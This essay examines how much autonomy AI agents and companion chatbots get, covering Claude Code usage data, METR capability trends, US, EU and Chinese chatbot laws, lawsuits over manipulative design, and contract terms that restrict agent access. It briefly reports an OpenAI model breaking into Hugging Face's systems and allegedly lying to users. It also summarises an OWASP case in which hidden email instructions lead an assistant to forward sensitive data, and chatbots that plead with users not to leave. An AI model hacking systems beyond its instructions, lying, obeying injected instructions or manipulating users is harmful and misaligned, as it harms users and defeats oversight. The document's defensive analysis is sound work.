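Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy than new users do. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study, reports that new users do so in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the same study on the personal site jc-aiwiki, the share exceeds 40% among people who have used the agent at least 750 times.

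This is strong evidence that people come to want more autonomy from the product, because the company had made less autonomy the default. But many experienced users still don't approve everything automatically, so a product that removed the choice would be more autonomous than they want for much of their work.

Interruptions rise less, from about 5% of turns after ten sessions to about 9% later on. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Someone who has stopped approving each command can watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This role falls between approver and observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is no longer asked for permission but can do much more than press an emergency switch.

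Other explanations could account for part of the trend. People who dislike the agent stop using it long before their 750th session, so experienced users are a self-selected group. Experienced users may also take on different projects. And some people probably turn on automatic approval because the requests are tiresome, not because they trust the agent. Anthropic could test this by giving a random group of users fewer but more informative requests. If those users turned on automatic approval less often than everyone else, the original requests were part of the reason.

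The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period studied. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were also learning to delegate larger tasks.

Anthropic describes the difference between what its models could do alone and what people let them do as a "deployment overhang". At the time, the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Comparing those five hours with Claude's 45 minutes of work is misleading, because Claude may do several hours of human work in that time, and a model that fails half the time is rarely reliable enough to work unsupervised.

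"Overhang" also suggests that unused autonomy is a shortfall for the company to fix. That may be right when users don't know what the product can do. But a programmer who could hand over an afternoon's work but prefers to check each part may simply want to understand the code. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have also argued that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies earn money when people ask for more, so this claim needs evidence that users are better off.

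Claude Code is a favourable case for autonomy because programmers can run tests and undo mistakes. An accountant who can't undo a payment to the wrong supplier may reasonably remain more cautious after 750 sessions. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people up to April 2026 reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

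### Simple pipelines against agents

An agent chooses its own steps as it goes. A common alternative is a pipeline, in which programmers set the order of the steps and a language model carries out some of them.

Early comparisons often favoured the pipeline. In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues built one called Agentless to repair faults in real software. It located the likely fault, wrote several possible repairs, and used tests to choose among them. It fixed 32% of the 300 faults in a standard benchmark, more than any open-source agent at the time. It cost an average of 70 cents per fault, less than most of those agents.

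Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reached a similar result that year in *AI Agents That Matter*, using short programming exercises. Asking a model again whenever its answer failed a test, with slightly more randomness each time, was about as accurate as using several elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. Many developers had reported only accuracy, so buyers could not have seen that they were paying for complexity that did not improve it.

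Those results are now out of date. The agents of 2024 often lost track of the task or repeated their mistakes, and much better models have since made long, flexible runs worthwhile in software work. Reporting cost as well as accuracy is still useful. In late 2024, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add autonomy only when that solution fell short.

Benthall and Clark make a more lasting argument for simple designs. To trust an agent, a company has to define what counts as success in its own business and build tests for it. It may then find that a smaller, more predictable model passes the same tests. The shop with four hundred questions about late parcels might find that most need only a tracking number and a standard reply. It could keep the agent for harder cases, such as a parcel that arrived open and empty.

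Benthall and Clark don't test their argument with an experiment, and both work for Monitaur, which sells software for governing AI. They may also underestimate the cost of building and maintaining many small systems. A company with fifty different office tasks might prefer one general agent, even if it is slightly wasteful on each task and seems to have more autonomy than the task needs, because it can be the cheapest way to cover all fifty.

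### Longer tasks, better agents

The best reason to expect agents to win more of these comparisons is how quickly they are improving. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

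A doubling time of 3.6 months means that time horizons grow roughly tenfold each year. If the same rate applied in the eighteen months after Shao and colleagues finished their survey, time horizons grew 32-fold. As in the illustrative model, such progress raises the level of agency that serves users best, so a company that leaves its product unchanged could go from offering too much autonomy to offering too little. This progress also makes Gwern's prediction that agents would tend to displace tools look stronger.

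The trend appears sound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR may be underestimating the models. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

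Whether a longer horizon saves people time depends on how easily they can check the work. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and an agent succeeds half the time. If checking takes one hour and the person redoes every failure, the average is 1 + ½ × 8 = 5 hours, which saves three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, one more than working alone. Raising the success rate to 80% cuts these averages to 2.6 and 6.6 hours, so a reliable enough agent can save time even when its work is hard to check.

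Models are also weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Such training is much harder for work whose value becomes clear only months later, such as choosing a research direction.

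METR's results therefore most strongly support more autonomy in jobs like repairing software, where tests quickly expose most failures. They give less support to autonomy for an agent that advises on which staff to promote, even if it writes fluent reports in minutes. An employer who buys the same agent for both jobs could reasonably let it work on the software overnight but require it to stop for a person's judgment on promotions.

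## Which laws and lawsuits reach the design itself

An employer chooses its software and signs the contract, so it can insist that an agent stop for approval, but a teenager talking to a chatbot has no such power. Until late 2025, hardly any law covered what a chatbot could do to prolong a conversation. Lawmakers have since required disclosures, restricted what products may do with minors and banned manipulative techniques. Scholars have proposed a duty of loyalty to users, and families and state attorneys general have sued over how the products are designed.

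In the illustrative model, with a side income of 2 per unit and no computing costs, the firm chose *a* = 7 when users would have preferred 5. An expected legal penalty of 2 per unit would bring it down to 5. A penalty of 4 would bring it down to 3, where users are no better off than at 7. If the law instead made the firm bear all of its users' losses, it would choose 6, because it would still earn the side income. A law that does neither leaves the firm at 7.

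### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot is artificial, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

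None of this limits how flattering or clingy the chatbot may be. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from using unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement, according to BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025), but the final law has no such rule.

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires similar disclosures and suicide protocols, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Only the attorney general can seek those penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The law covers only products that combine memory, unprompted questions about emotions and a continuing personal dialogue, so a company can avoid it by removing the memory. The definition may therefore discourage persistent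 memory slightly more than the law's requirements do.

A common criticism of disclosure is that users already know they are talking to a machine. The evidence mostly supports this for adults who use AI companions. The people who grew attached to a warm persona in Kirk and colleagues' experiment had signed up to talk to an AI, and those who mourned GPT-4o knew which model they missed. This kind of attachment dates back to the first chatbots. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

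Even on Character.AI, where active users averaged about two hours a day, most sessions probably ended before the first three-hour reminder was due. None of this evidence tests reminders directly. A company could test them by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing how long people in each group stay and how they feel a month later. Reminders might do more for children, or for someone whose chatbot has claimed to be conscious.

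Disclosure matters more to people who never chose the product. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, so someone who receives an agent's email may not know that a machine wrote it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers this case better than the American laws on AI companions do. It requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

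### What products may do with minors

In 2026 California and New York began to regulate the design itself. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. New York's governor signed a second companion law on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The table compares the texts of the two laws, taken from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

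| | California's SB 1119 | New York's second law |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | No claims to be sentient or feel emotion, no romance, no claim to a special relationship | No suggestion of being human, alive or emotional, no personal relationship, no personal opinions |
| Flattery | None that is excessive for the context | None |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception at 16 and 17 if the company has effective safeguards | No personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
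| Messages and time | Push notifications off, one hour per session and two hours per day by default | No time limit |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Start | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In California only a parent can change the defaults. The chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest that the child needs to return often, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going.

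These rules lower the return on persona and persistence. Suppose that replies that discourage users from leaving raised a companion app's revenue by a tenth. Character.AI earned 44 cents per user in August 2026, and at that monthly rate the increase would be about 53 cents per child per year. A full California penalty for negligence is $5,000 per child, so the tactic would lose money if the yearly chance of paying it exceeded about one in 9,500.

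California also bans companies from selling children's data or using personal information from their chats to target them with ads, which reduces the side income from child users. New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Such an order might cover a reward model trained on children's conversations, and losing that model would hurt a company more than deleting the logs.

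A company can avoid most of this by excluding minors, as Character.AI did. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that such a company only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so. The law then gives it no reason to change what it sells to adults.

Companies that don't want to check ages have a stronger incentive to offer a plain product with little memory, because it becomes the cheapest one to offer. California lets them apply the children's protections to everyone, and New York forbids the listed features for any user the company hasn't established is an adult. Eichen and Leong think California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, since a product need only be capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship.

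California may have left a gap in its protection of minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for them, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules start six months later. During those six months, Californian teenagers would seem to have no state right to a reminder every three hours.

New York's rules are broad enough to block some uses that teenagers want. A 17-year-old could not argue with a pirate character, because the pirate is a fictional human. A student who asked which of two essay openings is better might get no clear answer, because the chatbot may not present anything as its personal opinion. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's limit on praise that is disproportionate to the context is also vague, but it lets a chatbot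 tell a child that a good poem is good.

Congress has done little so far, according to Levy. The GUARD Act, which two senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

### Bans on manipulation

Adults get less protection. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

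A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended the harm, and a recital to the Act mentions harm that builds up over time. But it would be hard to show that a minute's delay is significant harm. The ban makes it less profitable to use the worst manipulation, such as talking a vulnerable person out of their savings, but it probably does little to stop companies from offering characters that sulk.

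The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and interfaces that steer people against their wishes. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the plan does not yet bind any company.

China's internet regulator was much more specific in its draft measures on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. When a user of an emotional companion asks to leave, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service would have to stop promptly without obstructing them. Providers would also have to issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and could not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The rule about leaving is easy to enforce because an inspector can test it by trying to end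 a chat, while enforcing the rule about design goals requires evidence from inside the company.

Regulators have also used privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million for processing personal data without a valid legal basis and for failing to check users' ages. The developer could fix both problems without making the companion less clingy, so the fine added to the cost of running the app but did not specifically make that persona less profitable.

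The United States relies on general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2025, advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika, alleging that its marketing was deceptive and its design fostered emotional dependence. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and test their companion chatbots for harm. The orders were part of a study and charged no one with breaking the law, so they imposed no limits on design.

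A wider state inquiry followed on 12 June 2026, when New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covers documents on user engagement and retention, among other things, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI says it is cooperating. The documents could show what the company did when a feature raised use without helping users.

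### A duty to act in the user's interest

When a law bans specific tactics, a company can look for one that isn't listed. A duty of loyalty would instead require the company to put users' interests ahead of its own when the two conflict, as a lawyer must with a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's personal data should owe them duties of this kind, as "information fiduciaries". The idea suits a chatbot that has stored a year of private conversations with a user.

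Such a duty comes closest to the test of excess agency. In the illustrative model, the firm that moved from 5 to 7 made its users worse off by 4 to gain 2 for itself, which is plainly disloyal. The duty would also cover autonomy, for instance if a company lengthened its agents' default runs only to bill more. But a court would need to compare the product with a simpler one, and evidence for that comparison seldom exists outside the company. The duty would work better if companies also had to run such comparisons and keep the results.

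Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another difficulty in 2019. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a business that depends on engagement may be unable to serve both shareholders and users. Their objection is strongest for free apps funded by advertising, since a company that earns its money from satisfied subscribers has less of a conflict.

Neither California nor New York included such a duty in these laws. OpenAI's Model Spec contains something like a voluntary promise that its models won't pursue revenue or time on the site at the user's expense. A state could sue a company for deception if the company knowingly broke a public promise like this, so the promise may have some legal force, but a company that makes no such promise avoids that risk.

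### Lawsuits over chatbots

In 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the characters' output was protected speech.

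Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they also meant that no higher court ruled on the central legal questions. Even without a verdict, the litigation helped persuade Character.AI to remove minors' access to open-ended chats.

OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, including one that Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. In three others, which concern a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court agrees, the plaintiffs couldn't sue under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless, but they could still try to prove negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

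States have sued too. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its human-like design and weak safeguards harmed minors. It was the first suit by any state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Because of Character.AI's bankruptcy, Kentucky would have to compete with the company's creditors to collect any penalty, so a penalty would do little to deter the company.

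Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win trust and increase engagement, and that its memory, which is on by default, draws users further in. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation of its consumer law, and damages for defective design. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

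On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging and then abused the trust this created, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI points to its age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before then.

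The eight states are using a strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta. Associated Press also reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion in a settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement sets no binding precedent, but it probably makes addictive design less profitable for an industry that expects to face the same lawyers.

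Courts have also begun to examine social media one feature at a time. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of the social media lawsuits, let claims proceed over weak age checks and hard-to-delete accounts but dismissed claims over other features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over addictive design. The analogy with chatbots is imperfect. Social networks mostly show what other people post, and a federal law, Section 230, limits their liability for those posts. A chatbot company's own system, by contrast, writes the replies.

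### Testing the reply to a goodbye

Florida's complaint relies on three tests of defective design. A product may be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the third test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable harm, and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. States differ on which test a plaintiff must meet.

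One way to weigh an alternative design comes from a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947 to decide whether someone had been careless. Adapted to design, it counts against the company if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the safer design, including any usefulness it loses, *P* is how much it reduces the chance of an injury, and *L* is how serious that injury would be.

The complaint's proposed alternative is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" it describes, which is too vague to give OpenAI much to compare. The alternative is much clearer when a chatbot replies to a goodbye. It can give a polite farewell, which costs nothing extra to produce and which De Freitas and colleagues used in their experiments with the same chatbot. *B* is therefore close to zero for most users, though someone who chose a possessive vampire character might miss the dramatic replies.

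The harm side of the formula is the difficulty. The most effective reply, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, delayed people by 82 seconds. Even a small harm can exceed a burden of almost nothing, but product-liability law generally compensates people for physical injury or damaged property, so nobody can sue over the delay alone. The reply would matter in court only as part of a more serious case. A family might argue that it kept a distressed teenager talking night after night, but they would have to show that it contributed to the injury, separately from everything else the chatbot wrote. State penalties suit this feature better because a prosecutor does not have to prove that each child suffered an injury.

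Memory would be harder to challenge in court. Turning it off also removes something useful, such as help finding the right part for the photographer's flash, so *B* is no longer close to zero. A plaintiff would do better to propose a narrower alternative, such as a memory that doesn't store health information.

The table applies the main rules to both the curiosity hook about one more thing and the reply in which the character pleads that it needs the user. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, since no court has decided such a case.

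| Rule | Whom it protects | Curiosity hook | Plea to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | All users | Allowed | Allowed |
| California's SB 1119 | Minors | Perhaps barred, as discouraging a break | Barred |
| New York's second law | Minors, and users whose age the company has not checked | Probably allowed | Barred, as an emotional appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | All users | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |
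| China's draft measures | Users of emotional companions | Probably barred | Barred |
| Design-defect law | People with a serious injury | Liability if it contributed | Liability if it contributed |

Both American laws that cover a chatbot character's plea for the user to stay do so because of what the character claims to feel. The hook keeps users talking without such claims, so a company that removed only the emotional language might comply with New York's law and still keep most of the extra time users spend after saying goodbye. A rule that the next reply after a goodbye must let the user go would cover both the plea and the hook.

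### Free speech, adult choice and small companies

The strongest legal objection to these rules is that a chatbot's replies are speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children does not automatically justify limiting what they see or hear. New York's ban on personal opinions looks vulnerable because it depends on what the chatbot expresses. OpenAI's opponents reply that speech rights don't protect its conduct, an argument that Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes in one of the Florida State University cases.

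Limits on session length and memory seem safer from First Amendment challenges than rules about a chatbot's persona, since they apply whatever the chatbot writes. But in 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment barred a claim over how social networks timed notifications of their own content, so lawmakers can't assume that every such limit will survive.

Adults may also object that they chose the persona. GPT-4o's admirers had tried a plainer model and preferred the warm one, and a ban for everyone would have overruled their choice. California and New York let adults have such a companion, but adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age. New York limits the privacy loss by requiring more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

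Compliance can favour large companies because they can spread the cost over more users. A $500,000 risk assessment, for example, would cost 50 cents per user for an app with a million users, but a tenth of a cent for one with 500 million. OpenAI supports SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It may want the protections, but it also gains if smaller rivals have to pay for them. After its settlement, Meta likewise urged competitors to adopt similar measures.

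California answers part of this objection by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032. Character.AI's August 2026 revenue would have put it far below that limit. Small companies must still check ages and assess risks, however, and some of them make apps whose farewells are among the most manipulative. A rule that only required apps to let people leave when they say goodbye would cost a small company almost nothing.

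### Why few of these rules limit autonomy

Most of these laws concern companion chatbots and exclude much of the work that agents do. SB 243 does not cover bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. SB 1119 exempts chatbots that an employer provides only to its own staff, and New York's law exempts systems that a business uses internally. If one of OpenAI's dots counted as a companion, the rules could restrict its friendly manner with a teenager and its memory of their conversations, but not whether it sends an email without asking.

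State officials began to ask about autonomy only after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have demanded an explanation. The suits that eight states filed in October also accuse OpenAI of creating models that hacked companies and lied to users. These actions concern a model that went beyond anyone's instructions, so they would not reach an agent that does what its seller intended but takes fifty paid steps where five would do.

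European law sets some direct limits on AI autonomy. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act classes systems that help decide promotions as high-risk and requires a design that lets people oversee and stop them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those duties. Such rules lower the return on autonomy where a mistake can damage someone's career, but not where software tests catch most errors.

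Ordinary liability can also restrain autonomy by making a business pay for its system's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot misdescribed its refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop that lets an agent answer questions about late parcels faces the same risk, so it has a reason to check refund promises before the agent sends them. The company that sold the agent has much less reason to worry about such mistakes, unless its contract with the shop makes it share the loss.

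## Purchasing terms and product choices that keep agency low

A buyer can limit an agent by writing the limits into the contract, without waiting for a court or a legislature. The terms have to be precise enough for a seller to price and for someone to check later. For example, the contract could say that the agent "may read the claim file and save a draft" instead of asking for "responsible AI", which is too vague.

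### Setting reach and supervision separately

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers a vocabulary for purchasing terms that keep agency low. Safin and Balta write for organisations that have to account for their decisions. They keep the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues defined and add five levels of agency. The table applies the agency levels to an office that writes to benefit claimants.

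| Agency level | What the system can do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only on text that someone gives it | Rewords a paragraph that an officer pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe internal tools | Checks a draft for missing dates |
| 3 | Read outside sources but change nothing | Looks up the claim and the rules |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Saves a draft letter in the file |
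| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Alters a payment |

Safin and Balta argue that an organisation can't choose a system's agency and autonomy independently. The more autonomously a system works, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so the less it should be able to change. They think a powerful system can work well if a person triggers every step, and an unattended system can work well if it only reads data. A system with both high agency and high autonomy is the hardest to justify. They sketch curves of equally workable combinations, but the curves are qualitative, so each buyer still has to find the right combination by testing.

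They then describe six tactics for changing a system's position. Three of them affect autonomy:

- A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step until a person approves it, however good the output looks.
- Escalation stops the work only when the system meets a case it can't handle reliably, for example because its confidence is low.
- Delegation hands a person's subtask to another agent, which raises autonomy.

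The other three affect agency. Tool provisioning adds or removes whole tools. Tool fencing keeps a tool but narrows its use, for instance by limiting a search tool to one set of documents. The tool enforces this limit, so it holds even if the model requests something outside it. Write staging makes the system save changes provisionally until somebody confirms them.

One of Safin and Balta's examples shows how these choices change over time. A public body used agents to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email them to the right department. At first a specialist could approve each email, but as the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and relied on escalation for doubtful cases. That saves a lot of work, but it fails when the system misclassifies a document with high confidence. Safin and Balta don't report how often that happened.

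They also rated the emails as reversible, because staff received them and could correct a mistake. The same rating would be wrong for a letter telling a claimant that their payments will stop, because the claimant might miss the rent or give up on an appeal before anyone notices the error.

### Least privilege and excessive agency

Security specialists give similar advice, based on what an attacker could do with an agent. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of software security risks, describes "excessive agency" as a weakness that lets a system do damage when its model makes a mistake or is tricked. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the weakness to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

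Its main example is an assistant that summarises email, whose developer has installed a connector that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. A read-only connector, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented this. The first two apply least privilege and, unlike the third, don't depend on the user being alert.

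The surplus access in this example arises because a developer picks a ready-made connector that is quick to install, and whoever built it included sending because another customer needed it. One broad connector is also cheaper to maintain than five narrow ones. A buyer may therefore get more agency than it needs even from a seller with no interest in keeping people on the product.

SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third on the 2026 list, behind prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) and the disclosure of sensitive information. It ranked sixth in 2025. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' judgment with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, one of the project's supporters, says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits if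 buyers worry about this risk.

A perfectly secure companion app can still plead with its users to stay, so a buyer needs other terms for persona, memory and cost.

### What governments require and what they advise

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to consider data portability and interoperability when buying AI, so that they don't become dependent on one vendor. According to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*, the rules took effect for new contracts on 1 October 2025, and teams of contracting, security, privacy and legal staff must look for lock-in and systems that are hard to audit.

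Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum* adds that agencies must write clear, specific requirements and use performance-based acquisition. In this approach, agencies describe the result they want instead of the method, which makes it easier to pay for finished work than for computing.

A companion memorandum covers how agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact systems, and must stop using any that don't meet the minimum standards. They can grant waivers but must report them publicly. These duties would probably apply to a system whose output largely decided who received a benefit, but might not apply to one that only drafted letters about decisions officers had already made.

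The memoranda bind federal agencies, which pass the requirements on to sellers through contracts. They don't cover purchases by a city's benefits office or a private company, and they deal more with oversight and dependence on vendors than with whether a simpler product would be enough.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by its media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that some tasks suit fixed workflows better than agents. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, warns that persistent memory raises the risk when an agent handles sensitive data, and lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. It also favours limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt, which a model may not follow. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*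 notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The most cautious official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It suggests considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. It also says that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed.

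None of this advice is legally binding, and the guide describes itself as general material. Taken literally, the advice would rule out using an agent on benefit claims, which are full of sensitive information. An office could reasonably conclude that it wants a drafting tool with very little agency, or that the agencies' advice is too strict for a system that can't send anything.

### A benefits office buys a letter-drafting system

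Suppose such an office sends 2,000 letters a month. Most are routine, but a few have to explain, for example, how three changes of income led to an overpayment. The office wants AI to draft the letters. The numbers and the terms below are illustrative.

The contract first sets a baseline that any agent has to beat. The office tests three methods on past cases that the sellers haven't seen: its existing template, a fixed pipeline that fills in a draft from the claim record, and an agent that decides what to look up. Staff time costs $30 an hour, the pipeline costs 40 cents a letter, and the agent costs $1 a letter.

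| Method | Staff time, routine letter | Total cost, routine letter | Staff time, difficult letter | Total cost, difficult letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 9 minutes | $4.50 | 30 minutes | $15.00 |
| Pipeline | 5 minutes | $2.90 | 25 minutes | $12.90 |
| Agent | 4.5 minutes | $3.25 | 12 minutes | $7.00 |

A seller who compared the agent only with the template could truthfully say that it saved money on every letter. Comparing it with the pipeline shows that the agent is worth paying for only on difficult letters. This term gives sellers a reason to improve results instead of adding features, and stops them from choosing a weak comparison. It fails if nobody builds a decent pipeline, or if the office counts time saved but not serious errors. Because models improve quickly, the office should repeat the trial, perhaps every year.

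Next, the contract lists permissions by task.

| Letter | The system may read | It may not read |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | Name, address and date of the claim | The rest of the file |
| Asking for a missing document | The same, plus the checklist of documents | Documents already received |
| Explaining a decision | The same as for an acknowledgement, plus the recorded decision, reasons and amounts | Medical reports and other people's claims |

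The office's database lets the system write only to a drafts folder when it works on any letter. The seller must ask before using the whole file to offer new features, so it gains little from building features that depend on broad access.

Vague definitions are the most common reason that contract limits on an AI system's access fail. If the contract allows the system to "assist with correspondence", a seller can argue that the system needs access to the entire mailbox. Permissions also tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid delays and never reviews it, until an attacker uses that access to approve payments. An expiry date on each permission would require someone to justify renewing it.

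The third term requires an officer to approve each letter before it goes out. This combines write staging with a checkpoint. It also gives the seller a reason to make drafts easy to check, for instance by linking each amount to the record it came from.

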